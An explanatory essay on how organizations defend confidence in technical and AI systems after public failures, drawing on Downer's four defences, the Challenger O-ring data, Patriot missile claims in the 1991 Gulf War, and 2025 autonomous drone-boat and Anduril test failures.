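# How organizations keep confidence in AI systems after publicized failures

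## How a failure counts as evidence, and how it gets explained away

Organizations that build or operate artificial intelligence (AI) systems often keep trusting a system after it fails in public. A failure demonstration is a public event, test or experiment that shows a system doing what its maker said it would not do. It can occur in a battle, a road accident, a product launch or a laboratory experiment. Afterwards, the maker may call the situation an edge case, one so rare or unusual that failing in it is weak evidence about normal performance. It may announce a remedy, usually a software update, that it says has removed the cause. It may also point to other tests in which the system did well. These replies have sometimes been right and sometimes badly wrong, and it is hard to tell which when they are made.

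Sociologists of technology and accident investigators have studied these replies for decades, mostly outside AI. Much of what they know comes from nuclear power and spaceflight, where public inquiries made memos and meeting notes public.

### Similarity, and the faulty thermometer

Engineers test a machine to learn how it will behave in actual use. The sociologist Trevor Pinch argued in a 1993 article, "Testing – One, Two, Three... Testing!", that predicting use from a test depends on a judgement that the two are similar. In *The Naked Launch*, a chapter of their book *The Golem at Large* (1998), Pinch and Harry Collins made this the crucial question about any test result: "how similar is the test to the actual use?"

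In *Epistemological Chicken*, John Downer, another sociologist, describes how jet engines are tested for bird strikes. Before the US aviation regulator certifies a new engine, engineers run it up to speed and fire an unplucked four-pound chicken into it, or an eight-pound bird if the engine is very large. They then fire a volley of eight smaller birds, followed by sixteen smaller still. The engine fails if it catches fire or disintegrates. The test predicts whether an engine will survive birds in flight only if a dead chicken fired from a gun is enough like a live goose, and a volley enough like a flock. Someone who distrusts a pass or dislikes a failure can point to the differences.

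The same holds for tests that involve far more mathematics. In *Put to the Test*, Marres and Stark (2020) recall Donald MacKenzie's study of American ballistic missiles, which the military tested by firing them from California towards the Marshall Islands. MacKenzie held that test results can always be challenged, but that people seldom challenge them because accredited practitioners agree by convention on what counts as an adequate test.

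A bad result leaves room for argument even when nobody disputes the similarity. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer 2013) gives the example of an amateur scientist who heats some water and finds that it boils at 98 degrees Celsius. The amateur has almost certainly found a faulty thermometer, not refuted the claim that water boils at 100 degrees. Predicting a reading of 100 requires that claim plus several other assumptions: that the thermometer works, that the water is pure, and that the air pressure is the same as at sea level. A reading of 98 proves that the claim or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but not which. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence, and trace it to the physicist Pierre Duhem.

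The amateur is right to blame the thermometer, because many other measurements support the figure of 100. If the thermometer is at fault, a second, sound one in the same pan should read 100. If it also reads 98, the amateur needs another explanation.

A new machine does not have centuries of measurements against which to judge a failure. In *The Golem at Large*, Collins and Pinch describe the "experimenter's regress", in which experimenters cannot be sure they ran a test properly until they know the right result, which is what they ran the test to find out. A developer's confidence in a system released last month may rest on little more than the thermometer does.

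### Downer's four defences

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. A much-cited estimate had put severe accidents at one per operating reactor in 100,000 years. Faith in such estimates largely survived, at least outside Japan and Germany: the number of reactors proposed, planned or under construction worldwide went from 547 before the accident to 558 in early 2012. Downer wanted to know how, and sorted what officials, experts and journalists said about the accident into four arguments. All four protect the methods by which experts had vouched for the plant. (The plant itself was past defending.)

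The interpretive defence is that the event does not contradict what the experts had claimed. The American Nuclear Society wrote that Fukushima "could actually be considered a 'success'", given a natural disaster on a scale that the original design had not considered. This defence relies on the "design basis", the set of assumptions within which engineers design and assess a plant. If they assume a flood of at most ten metres and a twenty-metre flood arrives, they can say that they calculated correctly and promised nothing about twenty. The everyday version is "it was never meant to do that". Downer replies that choosing the design basis is the harder half of risk assessment, so omitting a possible tsunami from it is a mistake in the assessment. The Fukushima tsunami was conceivable, because geologists knew that a similar wave had struck the area in 869, and their data suggested a return about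 every thousand years (Downer 2014, *In the Shadow of Tomioka*).

Calling a failure an "edge case" is usually a relevance defence, which claims that the failed system or situation is unlike the ones that matter. It overlaps with the interpretive defence when the maker adds that it never promised to handle such cases. After Fukushima, people said that the tsunami was a freak, that the reactors were an old design, and that Japan's regulators were unusually lax. Downer points out that 23 American plants used the same General Electric reactor, which US authorities had also assessed and approved. He also notes that officials had earlier used the relevance defence for both Soviet and Western reactors. Three years before the Chernobyl disaster, the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency judged that a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island in the US was "practically impossible"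 with the Soviet design. After Chernobyl, Western officials spoke of "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident".

The compliance defence, usually called "operator error", is that the system was sound but people did not follow the rules. Reporters found that TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima, had for years covered up breaches of regulations, including data about cracks in cooling pipes. Downer takes this defence more seriously than the first two, since some people plainly did break rules. But people everywhere break rules at some rate, and an assessment that leaves this out is wrong in the same way as one that gets the frequency of earthquakes wrong. No rulebook can cover every situation either, so even perfectly obedient operators would sometimes have to guess.

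The last defence, redemption, is that the flaw was real but the experts have corrected it. Software companies say "fixed in the next version". After Fukushima, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed its own assessments, found that it had given too little weight to threats to emergency generators, and began to revise them. It then licensed two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to adopt the changes its review might produce, and its chairman voted against the decision for that reason. Downer's deeper complaint is that even when experts make every promised change, they learn little about the errors that no accident has exposed yet. Wide safety margins do not help much, because they cover miscalculations of known dangers, and some accidents come from dangers that nobody included in the calculation.

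Downer found the four arguments combined in the same accounts, although they fit together badly, since someone who holds that nothing failed has nothing to fix. In the 2014 paper, he argues that genuine ambiguity in complex technical claims often explains this better than deception does.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

Organizations use all four defences after a failure too large to ignore. They also come to accept small failures, and the standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The shuttle's two booster rockets were built from stacked segments. A primary rubber O-ring sealed each joint between segments, with a secondary O-ring behind it as a backup. On this flight, one joint on the right-hand booster failed.

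The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported later that year, traced the trouble back to 1977, when the joint bent open in a pressure test. The designers had expected it to close. A NASA engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, thought the effect was harmless, and the design stayed the same.

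Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a primary ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inch, and nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight. When more erosion turned up in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that it could never exceed 0.090 inch, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inch missing still held pressure. Flights continued on the basis of that margin of about five per cent. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. When a member of the commission's panel asked why anyone would close it at that point, Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had written the memo, said he had been asked to.

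The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this pattern the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known departure from a safety standard because nothing terrible has followed yet. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, called it "a kind of Russian roulette". Someone playing Russian roulette knows the danger, but as *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Vaughan's account, the process doesn't require bad actors, and the engineers and managers who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. If that is right, an organization's sincerity after a failure is poor evidence that its confidence is justified.

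Barkett and colleagues list four mechanisms that recur in the research on such cases. Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution. People treat the absence of disaster so far as evidence of safety, a habit experimenters have also found in individuals judging near misses. Outside overseers grow too close to those they oversee. The ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from reaching the people who decide. The Challenger launch is an example of this last mechanism. According to the Presidential Commission, those who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings or that Thiokol had at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C).

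### The O-ring data

Selective testing means running, counting or publishing only some of the tests that bear on a claim. It affects what evidence a defence later has to explain. It need not be deliberate, and the O-ring record contains examples of all three kinds.

Evidence of a fault can be missing because an organization didn't run the tests. In 1980 a review committee asked NASA to fire full-scale shuttle motors with the propellant at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. NASA answered that the tests already completed or planned were enough. Evidence can also be missing because results were left out of reports. After the coldest flight up to then, in January 1985, an 18-page briefing included a warning that low temperature made hot gas more likely to blow past an O-ring. By the time the matter reached the top-level review, the briefing had been reduced to a single chart that didn't mention temperature.

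The third is counting only some of the results, and it happened on the night before the launch. Managers and engineers discussed whether the forecast cold was dangerous, and they compared the temperatures of the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage. If one looks only at the joints between booster segments, called field joints, there were seven such flights, at joint temperatures from 53 to 75°F. Four were colder than 65°F and three were warmer, which looks like no pattern at all. The trouble is the flights that are missing from the comparison. Every flight known to have come back undamaged was a warm one. Put them back, using the commission's own flight table, and the picture changes:

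| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Damage to a field joint | Damage to a field or nozzle joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or colder | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or warmer | 20 | 3 | 10 |

("Damage" includes signs of heating. The boosters from one warm flight sank at sea, so nobody could inspect them.)

The commission concluded that damage was almost certain with the joint below 65°F (18°C). Its widely repeated figures, damage on four out of four colder flights against three out of twenty warmer ones, are in the third column. They cover only the field joints and leave out the joints that attach the nozzle. With those included, the contrast shrinks to four out of four against ten out of twenty. If damage had fallen at random among the 23 flights with known results, the chance that all four of the coldest were damaged would have been about 1 in 250 on the narrow count and about 1 in 9 on the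 wide one. So the textbook example of selective counting also depends on a choice about what to count. There is a decent reason for counting only field joints, though it doesn't come from the numbers alone. A field joint destroyed the shuttle, and Thiokol had already judged in August 1985 that field joints posed the greatest potential risk, because their backup ring might lose contact with the metal.

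Higher pressure in the seal tests might explain some of the damage, but not all of it. Before each flight, technicians checked the seals by pumping air between the rings, and from early 1984 they used a higher pressure. Engineers at both organizations suspected that the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and let hot gas through. All four cold flights came after the change, so their damage could in principle be due to pressure rather than cold. But of the fifteen flights with the higher pressure in the field joints, all four cold ones came back with field-joint damage, compared with two of the eleven warm ones. The link with temperature therefore remains, though the numbers are very small.

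The ground tests suggested the opposite. Thiokol fired eight test motors with joints at 61°F or colder, one of them at 40°F, and the commission's table lists no field-joint damage on any of them. An engineer who gave those firings the same weight as flights would have found them reassuring. The commission gave a reason to weigh them less, which was that the test motors lay on their sides and nobody had required Thiokol to set them up as they would be in flight. Pinch's question about similarity applied both to these tests and to the launch. Challenger's joint was at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight. Even with every flight on the chart, someone had to judge how far experience at 53°F held at 31°F.

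### When the explanation is right

Engineers have a good answer to much of this. Machines improve when engineers find the cause of a failure and fix it, and a company that abandoned every design at the first bad result would never finish one. Downer does not dispute this. He grants that the four defences contain "a degree of truth", and remarks that Newton did not give up on gravity because he couldn't explain how birds fly. Airliners owe their reliability to lessons from billions of flights and thousands of accidents.

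He attaches two conditions to the aviation story, though: the public tolerated many crashes in the early decades, and manufacturers have innovated cautiously. Their caution matters because a lesson from one aircraft helps with the next only if the two are much alike. A developer that replaces its AI model every few months can rely less on lessons from earlier models.

NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, and the joint never caused another disaster, so the redemption defence was correct on that point. But on 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on its way home. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* recounts that NASA then carried out the contingency plan it had drawn up after Challenger. The cause was a piece of insulating foam that had struck the wing during launch. NASA had seen foam strikes on earlier flights and had come to accept them, a habit that the 1986 remedy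 had left in place.

The defences organizations offer after a failure can be tested, because anyone who offers one is making a claim about what will happen next or what a search of the records will find. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss them as excuses, or to accept them because they sound like engineering.

| Argument | Everyday phrase | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|---|
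| Interpretive | "It was never meant to do that" | The maker stated the limit before the event, and the system works within it |
| Relevance | "Edge case" | The failure stays rare as use grows, and supposedly different systems do not repeat it |
| Relevance, applied to an experiment | "It was just a test" | The failure does not appear outside the test |
| Compliance | "Operator error" | The failure goes away when people follow the rules, and ordinary people can follow them |
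| Redemption | "Fixed in the next version" | The failure stops after the remedy, under the conditions that first produced it |
| Selective testing | "It does well in our tests" | Tests that the maker did not choose give the same result |

The same checks apply to a missile battery, a robotaxi and a chatbot, but they have limits. A fault that occurs once in a million miles probably won't recur in the next thousand, whether or not anyone has fixed it. A month without failures after a software update is therefore weak evidence that the update worked, and small numbers of failures need their own statistical methods. Where one failure could be a catastrophe, organizations can't test an assessment by waiting for failures; Downer asks how many nuclear accidents it would take before anyone could call the assessments accurate. Finally, an explanation that was reasonable when the organization gave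 it may still turn out to be wrong, so whether it was reasonable and whether it was correct are separate questions.

Organizations may also change their safety rules after a failure. Barkett and colleagues expect an organization that is learning to revise its rules in response to new safety information, and one that is normalizing deviance to loosen them in response to competitors' moves. They present this as a partial test and concede that the evidence to settle the question for AI developers is not yet available.

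A prediction is also useless if nobody acts when it fails. Thiokol's revised model predicted that erosion could not exceed 0.070 inch, but a nozzle ring from a flight launched on 29 April 1985 had lost 0.171 inch. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row.

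## Patriot missiles in the 1991 Gulf War

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its computer tracks incoming aircraft and missiles by radar, predicts their paths and steers interceptor missiles towards them, and crews can let it fire automatically. Patriot predates modern AI. Its main computer was a 1970s design, and programmers wrote its rules by hand. The case is still relevant because the US Army publicly vouched for this automated weapon on very little evidence. Auditors, physicists and a committee of Congress then spent years checking the Army's claims, so the dispute is unusually well documented.

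In January 1991 a US-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. About 80 came down in or near the two countries. They were Scuds, Soviet ballistic missiles that Iraqi engineers had lengthened to roughly double their range. Patriot crews fired at 44 to 47 of them, in the first combat use of any ballistic missile defence.

*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explains that engineers designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. They expected crews to move it after a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War it had to intercept Scuds, which fell at about two kilometres a second and tended to break up on the way down, so that a warhead arrived among pieces of its own fuel tank.

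A Patriot interceptor explodes near its target and sprays metal fragments, so it was hard to see whether an interception had succeeded. According to *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the House Committee on Government Operations' summary of its 1991 and 1992 investigation, the computer recorded a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near the point where the target should have been, even if the fuse went off at up to six times the effective distance. Crews saw "probable kill" on a screen, and television viewers saw a flash in the sky. The committee thought that many of the people who announced successes, including Bush and Schwarzkopf, probably didn't know they were wrong.

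### From 33 out of 33 to 9 per cent

Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a Congressional Research Service study, collected the official statements day by day. On 30 January General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition's American forces, said that Patriots had engaged 33 Scuds and destroyed all 33. Two weeks later President George H. W. Bush put the figure at 41 out of 42 in a speech at a factory of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer. After the war the figures fell, and what they measured also changed.

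| When | Official figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1991 | 33 of 33 | Scuds "destroyed" |
| 15 February 1991 | 41 of 42 | Scuds "intercepted" |
| March 1991 | 45 of 47 (96%) | Scuds "successfully intercepted" |
| December 1991 to February 1992 | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel | Warheads destroyed, disabled or diverted from the protected area |
| April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel | Scuds hit, whether or not the warhead was destroyed |
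| April 1992 | 52% overall | Warheads the Army believed destroyed |
| April 1992 | 25% overall | Warheads the Army had high confidence were destroyed |

In September 1992 auditors examined the last group, the engagements in which the Army was most confident. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a kill, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, in about 9 per cent of engagements, or roughly four Scuds. For the rest of the group, another 16 per cent of engagements, there was weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that an interceptor had come close.

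The 9 per cent is the share of Scuds with good surviving evidence that a Patriot destroyed them, so the true success rate could have been higher. The report that gave the figure was subtitled "Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed". People often quote the figure as Patriot's success rate, and Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reported it as the share of Scuds that Patriots destroyed.

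Good evidence was scarce partly because the Army had chosen not to collect it. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders did not use portable ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. After the war, the Army therefore relied mainly on two documents. Davis (1992) criticized both in *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony to Congress on GAO's behalf. One was a spreadsheet summarizing telephone calls, many of them to units in the Gulf. In several entries, crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer responsible for the spreadsheet said he had never meant it to analyze performance.

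The Army also cited a draft report on ground damage, for which one engineer had spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia visiting craters days or weeks after the impacts. The draft covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, but the Army cited it for all of them. Where nobody had found damage from a warhead, the draft assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead in the air, even though some units had not looked for damage.

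Testing that assumption required a comparison with Scuds that no Patriot had engaged. If a Scud landed without exploding after a Patriot went off near it, the Patriot may have disabled it, or the warhead may have been a dud. The House committee reported that some of the Scuds no Patriot engaged had also broken up and landed as duds or only partly burned. People had left these Scuds out of their analysis, just as the O-ring discussion had left out the undamaged flights.

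The Army responded to criticism by dropping the spreadsheet, gathering more records and sorting its claims by confidence. Hildreth had complained that the original scoring had no category for "unknown", and the revised study scored two engagements that way. But the scoring team came from the Patriot office and related Army offices, with paid analysis from Raytheon.

### What counted as an intercept

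On 26 January, an American briefer in Riyadh announced that Patriots had intercepted all nine Scuds fired the night before. He added that one warhead had survived, fallen on the city and exploded, killing one person and injuring about 23. A reporter asked whether anyone was investigating why the Patriot had failed to stop it. The briefer replied that the Patriot had done what it was told to do, which was to hit the missile. Four days later, Schwarzkopf claimed that all 33 engaged Scuds had been "destroyed".

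By July 1991 the Department of Defense had a written definition of a successful intercept: one that prevented damage to the protected area by killing the warhead, diverting it, or both. Israeli assessors counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. The same engagement can therefore be a success under one standard and a failure under the other. Which standard is more sensible depends on what is being defended, because diverting a warhead from an airfield into the desert is a real success, but diverting it from one part of Tel Aviv to another achieves little.

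This is a form of what Downer calls the interpretive defence, and it would be stronger if the looser standard had come first. The Army upgraded Patriot twice in the late 1980s. According to Davis, the first upgrade gave it some self-defence but no ability to destroy a warhead, and the second, the version sent to the Gulf, was meant to add that ability. The aim before the war was therefore to destroy warheads, and diverting them became an official measure of success afterwards.

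There is also a physical problem with diversion. In *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, a review by six physicists, Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) point out that a few 50-gram fragments have too little momentum to push a warhead noticeably off course. Unless the blast itself moved the warhead, the fragments could divert it only by changing its aerodynamics. Scuds that broke up followed erratic paths anyway, so the predicted landing point was a poor baseline for measuring diversion.

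### The argument over the video

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to use news footage to make up for the missing data. His testimony to Congress, *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (1992), reported about 25 clear misses over Saudi Arabia and one clear hit, which might have been on a piece of fuel tank. He estimated that the intercept rate was well below 10 per cent and possibly zero.

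He also calculated how likely this footage would be if the Army were right. Crews fired about three interceptors at each Scud. If each interceptor has a probability *p* of destroying the target, the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. For that chance to be 80 per cent, *p* has to be about 0.42, so cameras should have caught roughly two hits in every five attempts. At that rate, the chance of a random sample with one hit and 25 misses is less than 1 in 60,000. If Patriots had destroyed 40 per cent of the Scuds, the chance would still be only about 1 in 17.

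The formula treats interceptors fired at the same Scud as independent, but they relied on the same radar and computer. The 80 per cent figure is implausible even without that assumption. The Saudi footage covered at least ten engagements, and a system that succeeds in 80 per cent of engagements has about a 1 in 240,000 chance of succeeding at most once in ten. The more serious doubt was whether Postol had interpreted the footage correctly.

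GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) collected objections from experts in universities, industry and government. A single camera gives no sense of depth. News cameras record 30 frames a second, and a Scud can move up to 70 metres between frames, so a Patriot that exploded right beside it could appear to have exploded behind it. Some of the tapes might have been spliced from different engagements. GAO concluded that nobody could rely on the footage to count hits and misses, although its staff did not do a technical review of the videos.

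Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, answered the frame-rate objection with a measurement that anyone with the tape could repeat. Air friction stops the fireball of an exploding Patriot almost at once, so its centre serves as a fixed point. Viewers can then compare the on-screen gap between the fireball and the Scud with the distance the Scud moves in one frame, which is the largest error the slow camera can introduce. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap was at least roughly three times this error. In an engagement over Riyadh on 26 January, the gap was nine times the error, or about 630 metres if the Patriot exploded in the Scud's wake. In 33 attempts across 18 engagements, they found no unambiguous case of a destroyed warhead.

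This answer seems good for the clear misses but less decisive for the handful of attempts in which the fireball covered the Scud. A panel of the American Physical Society asked Sullivan and colleagues to look into the dispute. They examined each technical objection to the video analysis and found the objections "largely wanting". They had no access to the Army's classified scores and did not produce their own success rate. Israel's wartime studies used recordings from the batteries, and what is publicly known of them also points to a low rate. Moshe Arens, a former Israeli defence minister, later said that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

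On the other side, Charles Zraket, a former president of the defence research company MITRE, argued from common sense that something must have stopped the Scuds. Each warhead carried 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish most houses, yet dozens of Scuds had fallen in each country without mass destruction. Part of the explanation is that some Scuds were duds and others landed in empty desert, but nobody had a full count of either.

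Collins and Pinch open *The Golem at Large* with this dispute. They attribute its persistence largely to the many meanings of success. Patriot might have hit Scuds, destroyed warheads, saved lives, raised morale or helped keep Israel out of the war, and evidence against one of these did not disprove the others. Their experimenter's regress also applies, because checking whether video can reveal a hit requires some engagements whose outcome is already known, and the outcomes were in dispute. The argument was partly settled when the Army gave up its near-perfect figures and the auditors found that its data did not support its later figure of 70 per cent, but how far the true rate fell below 70 per cent remained unresolved.

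### The clock error at Dhahran

On the evening of 25 February 1991, a Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot battery responsible for the area, never fired at it. GAO's report traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

After Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to calculate a small region of sky, called the range gate, where the object should appear next. The computer ignores everything outside the gate. If the object appears inside it, the computer confirms that it is a Scud and keeps tracking it.

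The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert that count into seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals, and the computer could hold only 24 bits of it. Going by GAO's figures, the rounding lost about a ten-millionth of a second at each tick. The loss accumulated for as long as the system stayed on, and the range gate drifted with it:

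| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the target falls outside the range gate and the system loses it. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its computer searched nearly 700 metres from the Scud's actual position, found nothing, and did not engage.

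Israeli commanders, who did use data recorders, had warned the Army. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received their finding that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials there thought the Israeli experience "atypical", because they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. This is the edge-case argument, or Downer's relevance defence. The Army could have checked the assumption by asking its batteries. It suited a system that moved every few hours, but in this war most batteries stayed in one place to guard cities and bases.

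The officials responded to the data by correcting the time calculation, and released new software on 16 February, five days after the warning. But they never used the Israeli figure to work out when the system would stop working. They knew that Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift exceeded 50 per cent. The shift grows in proportion to time, so 20 per cent after eight hours means 50 per cent after 20 hours. On 21 February the office told crews that "very long run times" could cause trouble, without saying how long that was. Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail.

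Rebooting Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock. If someone at Alpha Battery had done it that morning, the clock error would have been too small to make the system lose track of the Scud. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because the Army needed time to arrange wartime transport.

Dhahran also shows how much a success rate depends on which cases it counts. The Army's rate of 45 out of 47 included only Scuds at which a Patriot battery had fired. Alpha Battery did not fire, so the deadliest failure of the war did not lower the rate. On 13 March, 16 days after the attack, an Army general told a House committee that "about the only problem with the Patriot was the generator".

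### Upgrades, and the war of 2003

Hildreth writes that Patriot's reputation helped to justify requests for Patriot improvements, more funding for the Strategic Defense Initiative (the research effort on defences against nuclear missiles) and plans for a limited defence of the United States. Four days before the Dhahran attack, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told senators that combat had "proved" Patriot's effectiveness. Postol objected chiefly to claims like this one. He regarded Patriot as a political and psychological success, and said that before the war he might have thought a 10 per cent success rate pretty good.

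By the end of the decade, Patriot's defenders were making a different case. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, two of them Raytheon engineers, argued in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999) that the critics' standard of success virtually guaranteed that Patriot would be judged a failure, and that the debate had lost nearly all significance because the system had gone through two major upgrades since the war. Parts of this redemption defence hold up. GAO checked the clock correction by redoing the key calculations, and the Army ran an endurance test to see whether long running times caused any other trouble.

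The 2003 US invasion of Iraq tested the claim that Patriot could now stop ballistic missiles. Early reports credited the new version with intercepting four of the six missiles that Iraq had fired at Kuwait, which Slate, wary after 1991, called impressive "if true". In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi missiles. It judged eight of the engagements successful with high confidence and the ninth probably successful. Other sensors had observed those eight, providing a kind of evidence that was missing in 1991. In May 2023, the Pentagon confirmed that Ukraine had used a Patriot to shoot down a Kinzhal, a Russian ballistic missile much faster than a Scud. One interception cannot establish a success rate, but it is reasonable to say that the upgraded system has improved at stopping ballistic missiles, which was its original failing.

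In the 2003 war, the Patriot failed in another way, by targeting friendly aircraft. Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value* lists three incidents. On 22 March a Patriot shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both airmen. Two days later an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot's radar after the jet's instruments warned that the Patriot was about to engage. On 2 April a US Navy F/A-18 was shot down south of Baghdad, killing the pilot, and officials believed a Patriot was responsible.

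Firing at false targets is a different fault from missing real ones, and Patriot was known to do it. The House committee found that at least 45 per cent of the 158 interceptors launched in the Gulf War had been fired at debris or false targets, and that crews had reported several unintended launches. Most of the false targets were debris, not aircraft. The committee asked for realistic tests of the system, the sort of work that the Pentagon's test office oversees. The Army's assessment of early 1992, which scored Patriot's performance against each Scud, left out false targets.

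## Autonomous boats and drones, and cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a $1 billion programme to buy thousands of aerial and maritime drones and the software to control them. Commanders wanted swarms that could hinder a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait. Ukraine had already crippled Russia's Black Sea Fleet with drone boats that cost about $250,000 each, but people steered most of them remotely. The US Navy wanted boats that could move in groups without human command, at up to a few million dollars each.

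By the end of 2025, journalists had reported a series of failures in autonomous boats and drones. Most happened in tests, so the makers could say something the Army could not say after Dhahran, that tests exist to find failures and a company that never fails isn't testing hard enough. That is often true, but it depends on what the maker and the customer do after the failure. The Pentagon office responsible for checking this lost most of its civilian posts that year.

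### Drone boats off California

In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off the California coast. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat ran into its side, went over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and published the story that August, identifying the makers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, American rivals. A few weeks earlier, in another Navy test, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and its captain was rescued from the water and declined medical attention.

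A person with direct knowledge of both incidents told Reuters that software failures and human error had combined to cause them. One problem was that the boats' onboard systems had stopped communicating properly with the external software controlling them. Because a fault like this lies between two companies' products, each company may be able to say truthfully that its own part works. L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats, said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

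After the failed tests, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for them, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two of Reuters' sources. Other sources said the Navy unit that buys drone boats was under review and might close. Still, Congress had just approved almost $5 billion for maritime autonomous systems, BlackSea was building dozens of boats a month, and by mid-August the unit under review was inviting proposals for larger vessels.

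In an April LinkedIn post, the same unit had announced a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats, calling it "a major step forward". The public learned of the July collision only because Reuters obtained the videos. Publicizing the success but not the collision is a form of selective testing.

### Anduril in tests and in Ukraine

Anduril Industries is an American start-up that makes drones, an unmanned jet and Lattice, software for controlling such machines. Investors valued it at $30 billion in June 2025. That November, Reuters reported failures of Anduril's products, as did The Wall Street Journal in *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* and The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarized the Journal's findings. OODA Loop's *US defense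 firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* carried Reuters' account of an Air Force test summary.

| System | Where and when | What went wrong | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats running Lattice | Test, May 2025 | More than a dozen did not follow instructions and automatically went idle | The Wall Street Journal, via The Daily Upside |
| Fury, an unmanned jet fighter | Ground test, summer 2025 | Engine trouble in one aircraft | The Wall Street Journal, via TechCrunch |
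| Anvil, a weapon against drones | Test in Oregon, August 2025 | Started a 22-acre fire | The Wall Street Journal, via TechCrunch |
| Altius, a winged drone | Two tests at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, November 2025 | One fell 8,000 feet nose first, and another spiralled to the ground | Air Force summary, via OODA Loop |
| Altius, as an attack drone | Ukraine, until 2024 | Crashed and failed to hit targets | Soldiers of Ukraine's security service, via TechCrunch |
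| Ghost, a reconnaissance drone | Ukraine | Struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation | Ukrainian military personnel, via The Daily Upside |

Shannon Prior, an Anduril spokesperson, told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments. Calling the failures isolated is Downer's relevance defence. The flying hours do little to support it, because calculating a crash rate also requires the number of crashes, and Prior gave no details behind the 2,000-hour figure.

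The idle boats are harder to judge. A designer may want a boat to stop when its software runs into a problem. Stopping is probably the safest response in an empty stretch of sea, but it is less safe when other fast boats are nearby, as the July collision showed.

### When failing in tests is a good sign

Anduril's main argument, however, was that it pushes its systems to the limit in order to learn. "Test failures are a natural – and intentional – part of that process," Prior said. The Pentagon likewise described its drone tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

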